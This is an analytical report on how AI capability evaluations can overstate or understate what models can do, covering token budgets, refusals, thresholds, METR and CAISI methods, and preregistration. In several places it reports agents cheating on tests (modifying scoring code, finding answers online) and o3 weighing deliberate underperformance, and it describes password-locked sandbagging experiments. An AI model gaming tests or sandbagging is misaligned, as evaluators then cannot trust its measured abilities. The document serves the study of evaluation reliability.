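At least two conditions differed between these tests. The December version used more computing power, according to BusinessGhana, and OpenAI had mentioned "aggressive test-time compute settings" when it announced the score. The model also differed, because OpenAI had tuned the released version for speed, Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. Neither difference changed the success criterion, because the same answers would count as correct in both tests. The two scores alone don't show how much each difference affected the results.

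The December score may well have been evidence of what o3 could do with enough computing. It was weaker support for the comparison with other models, unless they had a similar computing budget, and a poor guide to what customers would get four months later. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, so a careful reader could have seen that the 25% was the top of a range.

OpenAI had also commissioned FrontierMath and owned its content, as Crouse notes in *OpenAI’s o3*. Epoch AI admits in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it announced the partnership around the time of the o3 launch but did not then explain who owned the problems or had access to them. This doesn't show that OpenAI misused its access, but readers in December couldn't take that access into account when they judged the company's score.

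### Why the known cases can't give a frequency

Counting cases like these is a poor way to estimate how common selection is, because outsiders can't detect it when a company selects among runs of an unreleased model on its own computers and doesn't mention it. Singh and colleagues could find private variants only because the variants appeared on a public website. Yamada and colleagues disclosed their own selection, and Epoch AI could test o3 only after its release.

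Readers can't tell from published claims alone how many developers hide failed attempts. If 80% of developers hid them and outsiders caught one in eight of those developers, the public would know of hidden failures at 10% of developers. The public would see the same 10% if only 10% of developers hid failures and outsiders caught them all.

Counting disclosures would be even more misleading, because it would make the most open developers look the worst. Yamada and colleagues disclosed that they discarded most of their system's ideas and manuscripts. Another team could have done the same, reported only that one of three submissions was accepted, and appeared to have selected nothing.

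## How dangerous capability can be understated

A developer who wants a low score on a test for dangerous abilities may not need to hide anything, because a poor test is enough to produce one, whereas a developer who wants an impressive score has to hide failures. *Frontier Lag* argues that a claim about what a model can do, made without describing how the ability was elicited, is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability also has to hold for the configurations that nobody tried.

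### Refusals and tool faults

In October 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a review of 6,390 logs from its own cybersecurity tests. Nine models from two unnamed developers had attempted each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times, using a simple ReAct scaffold with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

AISI's researchers read a sample of the failed runs and then searched the logs for the problems they had noticed. The model names are AISI's labels.

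| Problem | What AISI found |
|---|---|
| Outright refusal | B4 did little but refuse in about 30% of its runs. B5 used a stock refusal phrase in 10% of its runs, and 31% contained a usage-policy warning. |
| Giving up | On ten unsolved tasks, 20–60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 called the task impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do. |
| Too few tool calls | B1, B2 and B3 used a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages. An agent that followed the scaffold's instructions would do so in nearly all of them. |
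| Misuse of a tool | B4 called the tool for submitting answers 60,000 times in 710 runs, often to enter a refusal. |
| Unused reasoning | A3 and A4 hardly used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to "high". |

AISI did not fix these faults and rerun the tests, so nobody knows how much they lowered the scores. AISI says B4 might have done much better. The size of the effect depends partly on how B4's refusals were distributed across tasks. Suppose a model solves a certain task 20% of the time when it tries. It has an 89% chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts, and a 79% chance in seven. So if B4 refused three runs in ten on every task, its score would have dropped only moderately. If it refused all ten runs on some tasks and none on others, the test did not measure its ability on the tasks it refused.

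The researchers began with failed runs. This can bias a success rate, but it is the right approach for testing a claim that an agent lacks a dangerous capability, because evidence of a hidden capability would be among the failures.

Refusals are likely to distort tests more as companies get better at training models to refuse. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity tests designed to get around its safeguards, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A tester who scored refusals as inability would conclude that Astra was less dangerous than Sol. When AISI tested both models with their cyber safeguards off, Astra broke into a simulated network in every completed run and Sol never did.

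### Budgets that run out too soon

The 2.5 million tokens in those tests were also probably too few. AISI and the security company Irregular each reran some of their private cybersecurity tasks with much larger token budgets. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models released since November 2025 could benefit from 10 to 50 times the usual budget. The agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Many testers had not tried budgets that large, although the average run at 50 million tokens cost about $10, which a criminal could easily afford.

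AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. It also found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points, which would be about 5.4 in this example. If a company had set its threshold for concern at 20%, the model would fall short at 17.5% with 10 million tokens but just reach the threshold with 14 million, and either budget would look reasonable in a published report.

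More runs don't make up for a token budget that is too small for the task. AISI estimates that its simulated company network "The Last Ones" would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A hundred runs at 10 million tokens would all have failed, and the usual statistics would have given a reassuringly narrow margin of error. Long tasks need the most tokens, so a fixed budget becomes too small for them first, and these are the tasks that matter most to a safety assessment.

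Larger token budgets help much more on some benchmarks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested budgets well above the usual ones on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but by about one point or less on two software benchmarks and a medical one. The usual budgets for the software benchmarks were already large, at up to 7 million and 16 million tokens. The FrontierMath gain was measured on only 12 problems and varied a lot between models.

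They also let agents submit up to 999 answers per run, and in half of the runs told the agents whether each answer was correct. That is fair for many cyberattacks, since an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, but it would be too generous for a task where the agent can't tell whether it has succeeded.

### Two measures of the elicitation gap

Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, tried to put a number on the difference that elicitation makes in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). It compared a simple scaffold that nobody had tuned with the best scores anyone had published, and extended both trends into the future. These were its forecasts in February 2025:

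| Benchmark | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 | When each would reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54% | 87% | January 2028 and March 2026 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | June 2027 and December 2026 |

On the software benchmark, a tester using a basic scaffold would have detected an ability nearly two years late. These figures were predictions rather than measurements, and luck and scaffolds built for the benchmark probably raised the best published scores. Apollo Research suspected that the gap on Cybench was narrower because fewer people had tried to get a high score on it. If so, a small gap between a basic scaffold and the best known one is weak evidence that little ability remains hidden.

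*More compute, more capability*, published by AISI in July 2026, gives a more recent measure. It estimates the length of cybersecurity task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, that length rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger token budget.

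The AISI and Apollo Research figures can't be compared to see whether the gap has grown, because AISI's is in hours and Apollo's is in percentage points. AISI also changed only the token budget, so a better scaffold might add to the 14 hours. It found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, which suggests that a budget adequate for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

According to "Frontier Lag", METR found in 2024 that elicitation mattered more than the model version on certain agent tasks. On other tests the version can matter more, so testing the wrong one can understate capability even when elicitation is careful. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that on one such test, The Last Ones, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out eighteen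 months later. Raising the token budget tenfold improved results by at most 59%.

### Early versions and discarded successes

Outside testers often work with a model that its developer is still training. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The earlier one completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the difference. But the later version also completed a test on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Someone who tested only the earlier version could have concluded that Anthropic's model couldn't do this, and would have been wrong about the later version.

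Developers can also understate a capability more directly, by discarding a success. They will often have a defensible reason to, because the agent may have cheated. An agent that finds the answer on a blog, for example, hasn't shown that it can break into a computer. AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cybersecurity evaluations.

An agent that cheats on a task hasn't shown whether it can do the task honestly. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of succeeding honestly on each run, and it cheats in four runs out of ten. The six honest runs have a 26% chance of all failing, compared with 11% for ten honest runs. If all six fail and the tester drops the other four, the evidence that the agent lacks the capability is weaker than ten honest failures would provide. The tester should therefore block the shortcut and repeat those four runs.

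*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents (2026)* points out that an agent may demonstrate a dangerous ability during a run and still miss the final goal. Counting only finished tasks would give that run a score of zero.

### Models trained to withhold an ability

All of this assumes that the model is trying to do well. "Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents" mentions that OpenAI's o3 considered in its reasoning whether to underperform on a capability test, then answered honestly. If a model did underperform on purpose, its score could be mistaken for that of a weaker model.

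Researchers can test whether a hidden ability is recoverable only if they already know the model's real ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception (2026)* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Testers then tried to get the full performance without the password. Fine-tuning the models (training them further) on a few high-quality demonstrations often worked.

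When a few demonstrations are enough to produce a hard skill, they probably revealed the ability rather than taught it, although a few examples can certainly teach a model what form of answer the grader wants. In these experiments the researchers could also compare the result with the model's performance when given the password, but testers of a real model have no such comparison.

"What Lies Beyond Perception" also describes adding random noise to the inner workings of such models, which raised their scores without the password. Noise should normally make a competent model worse, so a rise is a useful warning that something was holding the score down.

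These results are encouraging, but a method that often works is not enough to rule out a hidden ability. The researchers also created the hidden ability themselves, in a way they understood, and the abilities of a model that learned to underperform differently might be harder or easier to recover. The experiments do support a minimum standard for testers, which is to fine-tune the model as well as try different prompts, because fine-tuning is known to recover hidden abilities.

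### A result published with its conditions

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of the network test mentioned above. The network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger security than The Last Ones and that AISI did not deliberately plant a route into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

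AISI's technical report also spends a good deal of space on caveats, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, summarises. They don't all point the same way:

| Condition | How it probably affected the result |
|---|---|
| AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. | The models did better than the public versions would. |
| A router error let the models reach protected internal services from the start. | They began with more access than AISI intended. |
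| The network had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. | The task was easier than an attack on a well-defended company. |
| One Windows security feature was off, and the software lacked the latest updates. | The task was easier. |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. | Unclear, since most companies' networks are quite different. |
| No person guided the models, and AISI could have used better scaffolds or larger budgets. | A skilled attacker with the same models might do better. |

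The router error is the most awkward of these. A developer could have declared all 23 successes invalid to support a rule-out claim, reporting that no model had broken in under the intended conditions, or left the error out of the report to gain publicity. AISI kept the results and disclosed the error, so the results still support the narrower claim that the two models could take control of this network from this starting position without human help. Only another test can show whether they could have done so from outside.

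The error affects the comparison between models less, provided all three had the same access. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and extra access makes a failure stronger evidence that a model can't do the task.

The run that stopped early matters very little. The lower 95% confidence limit on the true success rate is about 78% for twelve successes in twelve runs and about 76% for eleven in eleven. If AISI had counted the interrupted run as a failure, GPT-6 Astra would have scored 92% instead of 100%, which should not change anyone's view of the danger.

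The token budget mattered far more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A limit of 50 million tokens, generous by the standards of a year earlier, would have turned at least half of its successes into failures.

### When the threshold changes

A developer can also keep the same test and change what counts as dangerous. The large companies have revised their published thresholds several times since the start of 2025, though not always in their own favour.

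When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion from the risks it tracked, which also included cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and its rules for model behavior, and that it wanted to reserve the framework for risks that met stricter criteria, including being severe and measurable. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework.

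Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also objected that the April revision no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's models, and that the company's list of changes didn't mention this. For rule-out claims, this is a more serious complaint than the removal of persuasion. Anyone who read the framework could see that persuasion had been dropped, but less demanding elicitation would let a company stay below the same threshold with weaker evidence.

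The documents show what changed and what reasons OpenAI gave, but it is an inference that OpenAI wanted to make launches easier. The persuasion case gives that inference little support, because OpenAI had not rated any released model above "Medium" for persuasion, so the threshold had not prevented a launch. It might have prevented a later one, and nobody outside the company can know how much that possibility influenced the decision.

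Anthropic's change log records a revised threshold for chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. A year earlier, the company had applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the existing threshold, though it had not established that it had. OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra in August 2026, when it announced that early test results were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". Treating doubt as a reason for caution gives developers much less reason to run weak tests, because an inconclusive result no longer clears the model.

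People can disagree about whether a model meets a threshold even if the threshold's wording never changes. Under OpenAI's framework, one way for a model to be Critical in cybersecurity is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws, but that its observed abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets". Three months later, AISI reported that the same model had defeated a network that AISI described as hardened.

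The two findings needn't conflict, since the targets and conditions were different. But a company that disliked AISI's result could reply that a network with no active defenders and one security feature turned off was never hardened in the relevant sense. That might be right, but it would be much more persuasive if the company had written down what it meant by "hardened" before the test.

### The danger of freezing a weak setup

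Preregistration can also make a misleading result look more trustworthy. Suppose AISI had preregistered its capture-the-flag test with the ReAct scaffold, 2.5 million tokens, ten runs per task and a rule that refusals count as failures. If it had followed the plan exactly, it would have reported that B4 failed tasks it had refused to attempt, and nobody could have accused AISI of moving the goalposts because the plan was time-stamped.

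The problem is less serious for claims about rates and comparisons. If the plan fixes a mediocre scaffold, the test still accurately measures how often an agent succeeds with that scaffold. A rule-out claim, however, is about what anyone could get the model to do, including people with more money or a cleverer prompt than the tester, and no fixed setup represents all of them.

Letting testers improve the setup freely doesn't solve this, because they can also stop whenever they like. A company could add tools and tokens until the score got close to the threshold, then declare elicitation finished, even though every change was legitimate. Allowing only amendments that give the agent a better chance would prevent some abuses, but it wouldn't specify when testers should stop.

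Testing in stages has the same weakness. The AI Security Institute has described a scheme that starts with quick automated tests and follows up worrying or surprising results with slower tests that involve more elicitation by hand. This is a sensible use of scarce staff, but a model that does badly on the quick tests can miss the thorough ones. The institute lists such false negatives as an open problem.

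Testers could stop raising the token budget once extra tokens no longer help, which is how AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets". But McFadyen and colleagues warn that scores may level off because of a time limit or a cap on turns, and completions on The Last Ones stayed at zero until the budget reached 30 million tokens. A tester who saw no improvement between 5 million and 10 million tokens could have stopped in good faith, wrongly concluding that a larger budget would not help.

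Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, this figure tends to fall and then rise, and its lowest point shows where more spending stops being worthwhile. The measure works well for a model that sometimes succeeds, but it is undefined when there are no successes, which is when a company wants to rule out a dangerous capability.

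AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* treats elicitation as something to study as rigorously as the test itself, and METR's elicitation guidelines separate spurious failures from real ones. Both make it harder to mistake a careless setup for a weak model, but searching for hidden ability still takes substantial resources. If each doubling of the budget adds the same few points to the score, each further step uses about as much of the budget as all the previous steps combined, so a tester with a reassuring score will always have a defensible reason to stop.

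## What outside evaluators fix, check and disclose

It helps to settle in advance which repairs are legitimate if a tester can always find a reason to stop or to make one more. METR tried to do this in March 2024 with guidelines for testing whether a model has a dangerous capability. It wanted the score to reflect what someone could get out of the model with a moderate amount of extra work. A thief could train a stolen model further, users of a public model will try many kinds of prompts, and a developer might even have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test.

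### METR's rules for repairs

Under the guidelines, testers have a development set of tasks, on which they may tune the agent, and a test set, which produces the score. They first train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold available. Then they run the agent on the development set, look at its failures and sort them into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Examples | What testers do about it on the test set |
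|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix and unrelated to ability | The scaffold cuts off the instructions. The model refuses on ethical grounds. The agent submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left. | Repair it. |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a tricky technical concept or can't use information from earlier in the run. | Let it stand. |
| Tradeoff: easy to fix here, but the fix may do harm on other tasks | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. | Stick to the policy they chose on the development set. |

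Testers continue until they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. They can also stop after the five most important types if fixing those only reveals new ones. They then move to the test set, where they can handle a spurious failure by fixing the fault and rerunning the task, patching the fault and letting the run continue, or counting the run as a success.

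METR lets testers choose how to handle spurious failures, but the choice can change the score a lot. Suppose that 40 of 100 runs succeed, 35 fail for real reasons and 25 fail for spurious ones. Counting the 25 as successes gives a score of 65%. Rerunning them instead gives about 53% if they succeed at the same rate as the other 75 runs. The higher figure is suitably cautious for ruling out a capability, but would be misleading in an advertisement.

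A third party can then read the logs. Each failed run needs a summary of what went wrong, and the reviewer checks that no spurious failures remain. The reviewer also checks that the tester tried to fix failures of that kind earlier or had a good reason not to, for example because they never came up on the development set.

METR's guidelines deliberately treat raised and lowered scores differently. Testers have to use judgment about which runs to exclude or repeat, but their choices must not lower the total score. If the score drops significantly, METR treats the drop as evidence that someone gamed the evaluation. This stops a company from avoiding an alarm by repeating only its successful runs, but still lets testers rerun spurious failures.

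Successes can be spurious too, and METR makes them harder to remove than spurious failures. Testers may change and rerun a task with a suspect success only if a clear bug made it differ from its specification, or if a new trial with people shows that it is much easier than they had thought. To exclude a task because the model memorised the solution, they need specific evidence other than a high score.

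METR's rule treats lowering a score as a sign of gaming, which works less well now that agents cheat more. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), METR has seen models modify the scoring code or obtain the answer used to check their work. A tester who excludes such successes will lower the score. The rule's exception for bugs covers some of these cases, but not an agent that looks up the answer online during a task that works as specified.

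METR called the guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that failures fall into these three groups. Its later work follows the same general approach. For example, the 2026 comparison of scaffolds included re-scoring and checks for cheating. In 2025 METR announced a scoring bug in its HCAST tasks, which led it to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*.

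### Reading the logs

Long agent runs produce far more text than people can read, so the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has language models read the logs first. CAISI deliberately had the models flag too much at first, including every internet search, because it could remove false alarms later but might never notice a case the models missed. People checked the flagged logs and refined the instructions. Several models reviewed each log, and where they disagreed, CAISI looked for an unclear rule. The models' reviews became much more reliable once the models had the intended solution to each task.

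NIST defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the agent broke a stated rule. This makes sense for measurement, since an unforeseen shortcut means the test isn't measuring what it should. But it also lets evaluators decide what they intended after reading the log.

CAISI had to make such decisions on CVE-Bench, where agents exploit a known security flaw. Its instructions had told agents to use only the information provided. CAISI later thought it reasonable for them to download the target's source code, as human researchers often do. The instructions had also failed to say that the agent must use the specified flaw, so an agent could get the required result with a generic attack that knocked the target offline. CAISI now allows the download and counts the generic attack as a failure. Both changes are improvements, though the first could raise scores and the second could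 lower them. CAISI published the old rule on outside information beside the new one, so readers can judge that change.

CAISI suggests that evaluators can find and discard the runs in which an agent cheated if cheating is rare, or have a model automatically mark them as failures if it is common. This saves work, but evaluators learn how common cheating is only from the results, and the two treatments give different scores. It would be better to choose one treatment before the test.

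Public logs let outsiders find problems too. CAISI learned from other evaluators' logs that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, whereas CAISI had allowed it. When users discovered that agents could find information about later fixes in the version history of some SWE-bench tasks, they could check the published logs to see how much this had affected the leaderboard.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations, lets a person connect to a running agent, send it a message, interrupt it or cancel the run. The institute's *Agent Intervention* explains that Inspect logs each of these actions and labels the person's messages as coming from the "operator". Readers who get the log therefore don't have to rely on the tester's memory or idea of what counts as help to learn how a person intervened.

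When people cancel a run, they can choose to score it or to treat it as an error. Someone who has watched the run go badly might be tempted to call it an error. Inspect records the cancellation in that run's log, but a developer can leave the log out of the published set.

### An international trial of agent testing

Government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tried out agent tests together in 2025. The United States did not take part, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). The participants were more interested in the methods than the scores. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for fraud, leaks of sensitive information, and cybersecurity.

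For cybersecurity, the group ran two unnamed open models on 119 capture-the-flag tasks, usually ten times each, and changed one setting at a time. Most changes, including new prompts and the removal of a tool, had little effect. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed runs on the harder benchmark, but doubling its budget from 2.5 million tokens barely helped because the model tended to repeat itself. Testers therefore can't assume that a limit caused a failure just because the agent reached it. AISI later found larger gains with newer models, so this result shouldn't be used to justify a small budget today.

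Technical faults were common. On Intercode, the easier benchmark, a keyword search found signs of them in 40% of Model F's failed runs and 13% of Model E's. Seah and colleagues recommend that testers consider excluding tasks on which agents repeatedly fail because of such faults. They also note that the tasks could still be solved in other ways, and that better models would probably have done so.

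How testers handle runs with signs of a fault could almost erase the difference between the two models. In the group's prompt experiments, Model E succeeded in about 68% of its Intercode runs and Model F in about 57%. If a tester dropped every failed run with signs of a fault and kept all the successes, Model E would rise to about 70% and Model F to about 68%, shrinking the gap from 11 points to 2. These figures are rough because the two sets of runs used slightly different settings. Few people would call the exclusions unreasonable, yet they would support a quite different claim about how the models compare.

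The cause of a failure can be hard to identify even with the log. One task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues blame this mistake for four failures in ten attempts. But in the log they print as an example, the agent sees the correct name in a list of files and later gives up because it can't factor a large number. The wrong name may have delayed the agent only briefly.

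In the tests for fraud and leaks, the group changed the scoring instructions partway through. The first version described only ways to fail, and some successful outcomes were labeled failures, so the group added definitions of success. It also updated some of the simulated tools after test runs but couldn't update them all. Since the report discloses both changes and its main purpose was to learn from such problems, this wasn't goalpost shifting. A company that made the same changes before a launch and published only the final pass rate would be harder to defend.

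The trial also gives a reason for caution about automated log review. Two models judged the agents' behaviour. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human annotators in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%. The models were usually more lenient. The annotators also differed in how they judged runs, as some always chose pass or fail while others more readily marked a run as impossible to assess.

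Detailed reporting at least lets readers catch mistakes. According to the report's key findings, higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt Model F but not Model E. The results earlier in the report show the opposite.

### Reporting standards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should disclose about benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The standard has 28 criteria, each of which a report can satisfy fully, partly or not at all. A developer has to state which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active, how it elicited the model's abilities, how many runs it did, and whether it tried other conditions. It also has to disclose how long its staff had to consider the results before deployment, a period that companies have sometimes cut to days or hours.

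Several criteria address goalpost shifting. The developer should say whether it decided before or after the test what score would indicate danger. It should also say what results would have changed its conclusion, and whether it preregistered how it would interpret the results, either publicly or with a credible third party. McCaslin and colleagues support preregistration as a protection against "goal-post shifting" when incentives are bad.

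A developer could still meet these criteria and leave out what readers most need. It gets full credit for stating *whether* it preregistered its interpretation, so an honest "no" appears to be enough. It must give the number of runs behind the published statistics, but not the number it discarded. McCaslin and colleagues say they grade the report and not the test, so a thorough account of a bad evaluation can get full marks.

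In their sample text, an imaginary developer generates up to three more answers, with different prompts, to any question on which the model first scores badly. Rerunning only the low-scoring questions suits a test for dangerous capabilities, but without the one sentence that discloses it, a reader would take the result for a normal success rate.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, ask for more than disclosure. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from advanced AI, and want regulators to make developers publish and defend the assumptions behind their safety claims. To conclude from a low score that an existing model is safe, a developer has to assume three things:

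- It has thought of all the important ways in which the model could do harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real, more complex ones.
- The testers brought out the model's full ability.

Independent experts would review the arguments, and if they found them inadequate, the developer would have to stop. The developer would therefore have to explain why it stopped looking for hidden ability when it did. Barnett and Thiergart think the third assumption may be defensible for misuse by people if testers get more access than the public, such as the right to fine-tune the model. They don't see how anyone could currently justify the assumption for a model that might cause harm by itself.

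Applied strictly, the proposal would therefore halt much AI development, which Barnett and Thiergart accept. A more modest version, in which companies only publish their assumptions, would still be useful, but it wouldn't prevent goalpost shifting because a company can write its assumptions after seeing the scores.

### What governments require

So far, government rules address who should test AI more than they address restarts or scoring. McCaslin and colleagues note that testing for dangerous capabilities is a key part of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that the Code suggests adequate staffing for external evaluations. Adequate staffing helps, but a team can still have too little time or access.

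In the United States, the requirements differ by state. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, review the laws and bills:

| Where | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Law since July 2026 | From 2028, large developers of the most advanced AI need a yearly independent audit covering catastrophic risks. |
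| California | Passed in September 2026 | Evaluators can earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to use them. |
| Connecticut | Passed in May 2026 | The state can choose up to five organisations for a trial scheme. |
| Virginia | Law since April 2026 | A state commission can study whether such organisations would be useful. |
| Federal government | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Large developers would need an assessment every six months from a licensed organisation. |

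Of the four state measures, only the Illinois one requires companies to let an outsider check them, and it doesn't take effect until 2028. Many of the bills acknowledge that there are no standards yet for assessing AI tools or the organisations that evaluate them, and rely on guidance from other bodies. A fully independent auditor could therefore still have no official rule on whether a failed run may be retried.

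Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom work for the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, want evaluators to issue unfavourable findings as well as favourable ones. They also want evaluators to limit each finding to the version and conditions tested, and to list with it whatever the review left out. These rules would make selective reporting harder, at least for tests that an outside evaluator has formally taken on.

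### The case against bothering with preregistration

Preregistration might seem unnecessary if independent organisations did the testing and published their logs. Readers with all the logs could see what the testers did, including every restart and repair, whereas a plan shows only what they meant to do. Readers could also apply their own success criterion, so it would no longer matter much if somebody had changed the official one.

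Logs also help with problems that no plan could have anticipated. "Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents" argues that even the most rigorous evaluators can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. People who write preregistrations can't either. A plan for SWE-bench would probably not have mentioned the version history before anyone knew that agents were exploiting it, but people could check the logs afterwards. If CAISI had frozen its original rules for CVE-Bench, it would have had to keep instructions that it came to consider wrong.

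An evaluator whose income and access don't depend on the result also has little reason to stop at a convenient score. A preregistered plan offers little protection by itself, because testers can write a vague one, or a precise one that commits them to a weak setup.

Much of this argument is right. When the claim is that an agent can do a task, the complete log of one unaided success is nearly all the evidence a reader needs, and a preregistered plan would add little. For other kinds of claim, the argument depends on readers having every log and the evaluator being free to do the job properly, and at present readers can rarely count on either.

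### Access, time and secrecy

Developers decide how much access outside evaluators get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that evaluators can often do no more than send prompts and read the replies. Exceptions include the tests CAISI and AISI run on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release. An evaluator who can't fine-tune a model, or test a version without safeguards, may honestly report a low score that is weak evidence of what the model can do. Some companies also don't usually disclose whom they work with. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions third-party assessments without saying who did them, so readers can't judge how independent the assessors are.

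Kalkar and colleagues point out that outside evaluations typically happen because a company agrees to them or pays for them. An evaluator who wants to be invited back therefore has a reason to please the company, even if nobody applies pressure.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. This should let the evaluators see much more, though the public may not benefit from the same visibility. Kalkar and colleagues report that there are already tensions over publishing the findings.

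*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that contracts specify the evaluators' access rights, partly so that a company can't cut off access once a review has begun or stop evaluators from following up a worrying result. This applies the idea of preregistration to the developer, because both sides settle the terms before either knows the results.

Short deadlines undermine good methods too. "Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations" finds that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't build a scaffold suited to the test or rerun failed tests. They therefore can't properly follow METR's procedure, which consists largely of finding spurious failures, fixing them and trying again. More time would produce better results, but it might delay the model's release.

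Secrecy is harder to criticise, because developers and evaluators often have good reasons for it. Logs can contain trade secrets, personal information or instructions for an attack, and publishing them can spoil a test. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, shows mathematically that private, randomly chosen tasks can encourage developers to improve their models broadly, and that this effect weakens as developers learn what the tests contain.

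The usual compromise is to let a few independent reviewers see the logs. McCaslin and colleagues similarly allow developers to leave sensitive details out of a report if an independent body sees and vouches for them. This is sensible, but everyone else has to trust the reviewers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that a developer's control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine that trust.

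Even fully open logs can mislead readers if some are missing. If a developer runs an agent five times and publishes only the log of the one success, readers will find nothing wrong with it. To learn about the other four runs, they would need something from outside the log, such as a dated statement of how many runs the developer planned.

### The evaluator's own choices

Independent evaluators also have to choose which runs to exclude and how to score the rest, and they may want an interesting result even if they don't care which company it favours. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a practical guide, assumes that the logs already exist and the analyst is exploring them, though most of its steps also suit tests of a question chosen in advance. Exploring logs is a good way to find faults, but it also creates Gelman and Loken's forking paths, because an analyst who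 had seen different logs might have looked for different faults.

"Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents" reports how often 13 agents succeeded at a task five times in a row on TAU-bench Airline, a customer-service test with 50 tasks. The average was 20.8%. After reading the logs, the researchers judged 25 of the tasks faulty because of mistakes in the database or grading, ambiguous instructions, or answers that contradicted the airline's policy. Without those tasks, the average was 40.0%.

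The retained half of the tasks averaged 40.0% and the full set averaged 20.8%, so the excluded half must have averaged about 1.6%. Broken tasks would explain a score that low, but so would very hard ones. The team has good evidence that the excluded tasks were broken. It checked each one by hand and later discovered that other researchers had already found many of the same problems.

However, the team began its search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, especially those on which the stronger agents did relatively worse. A search that starts from failures can miss tasks that accept wrong answers. If the remaining 25 tasks include any of these, 40.0% is too high.

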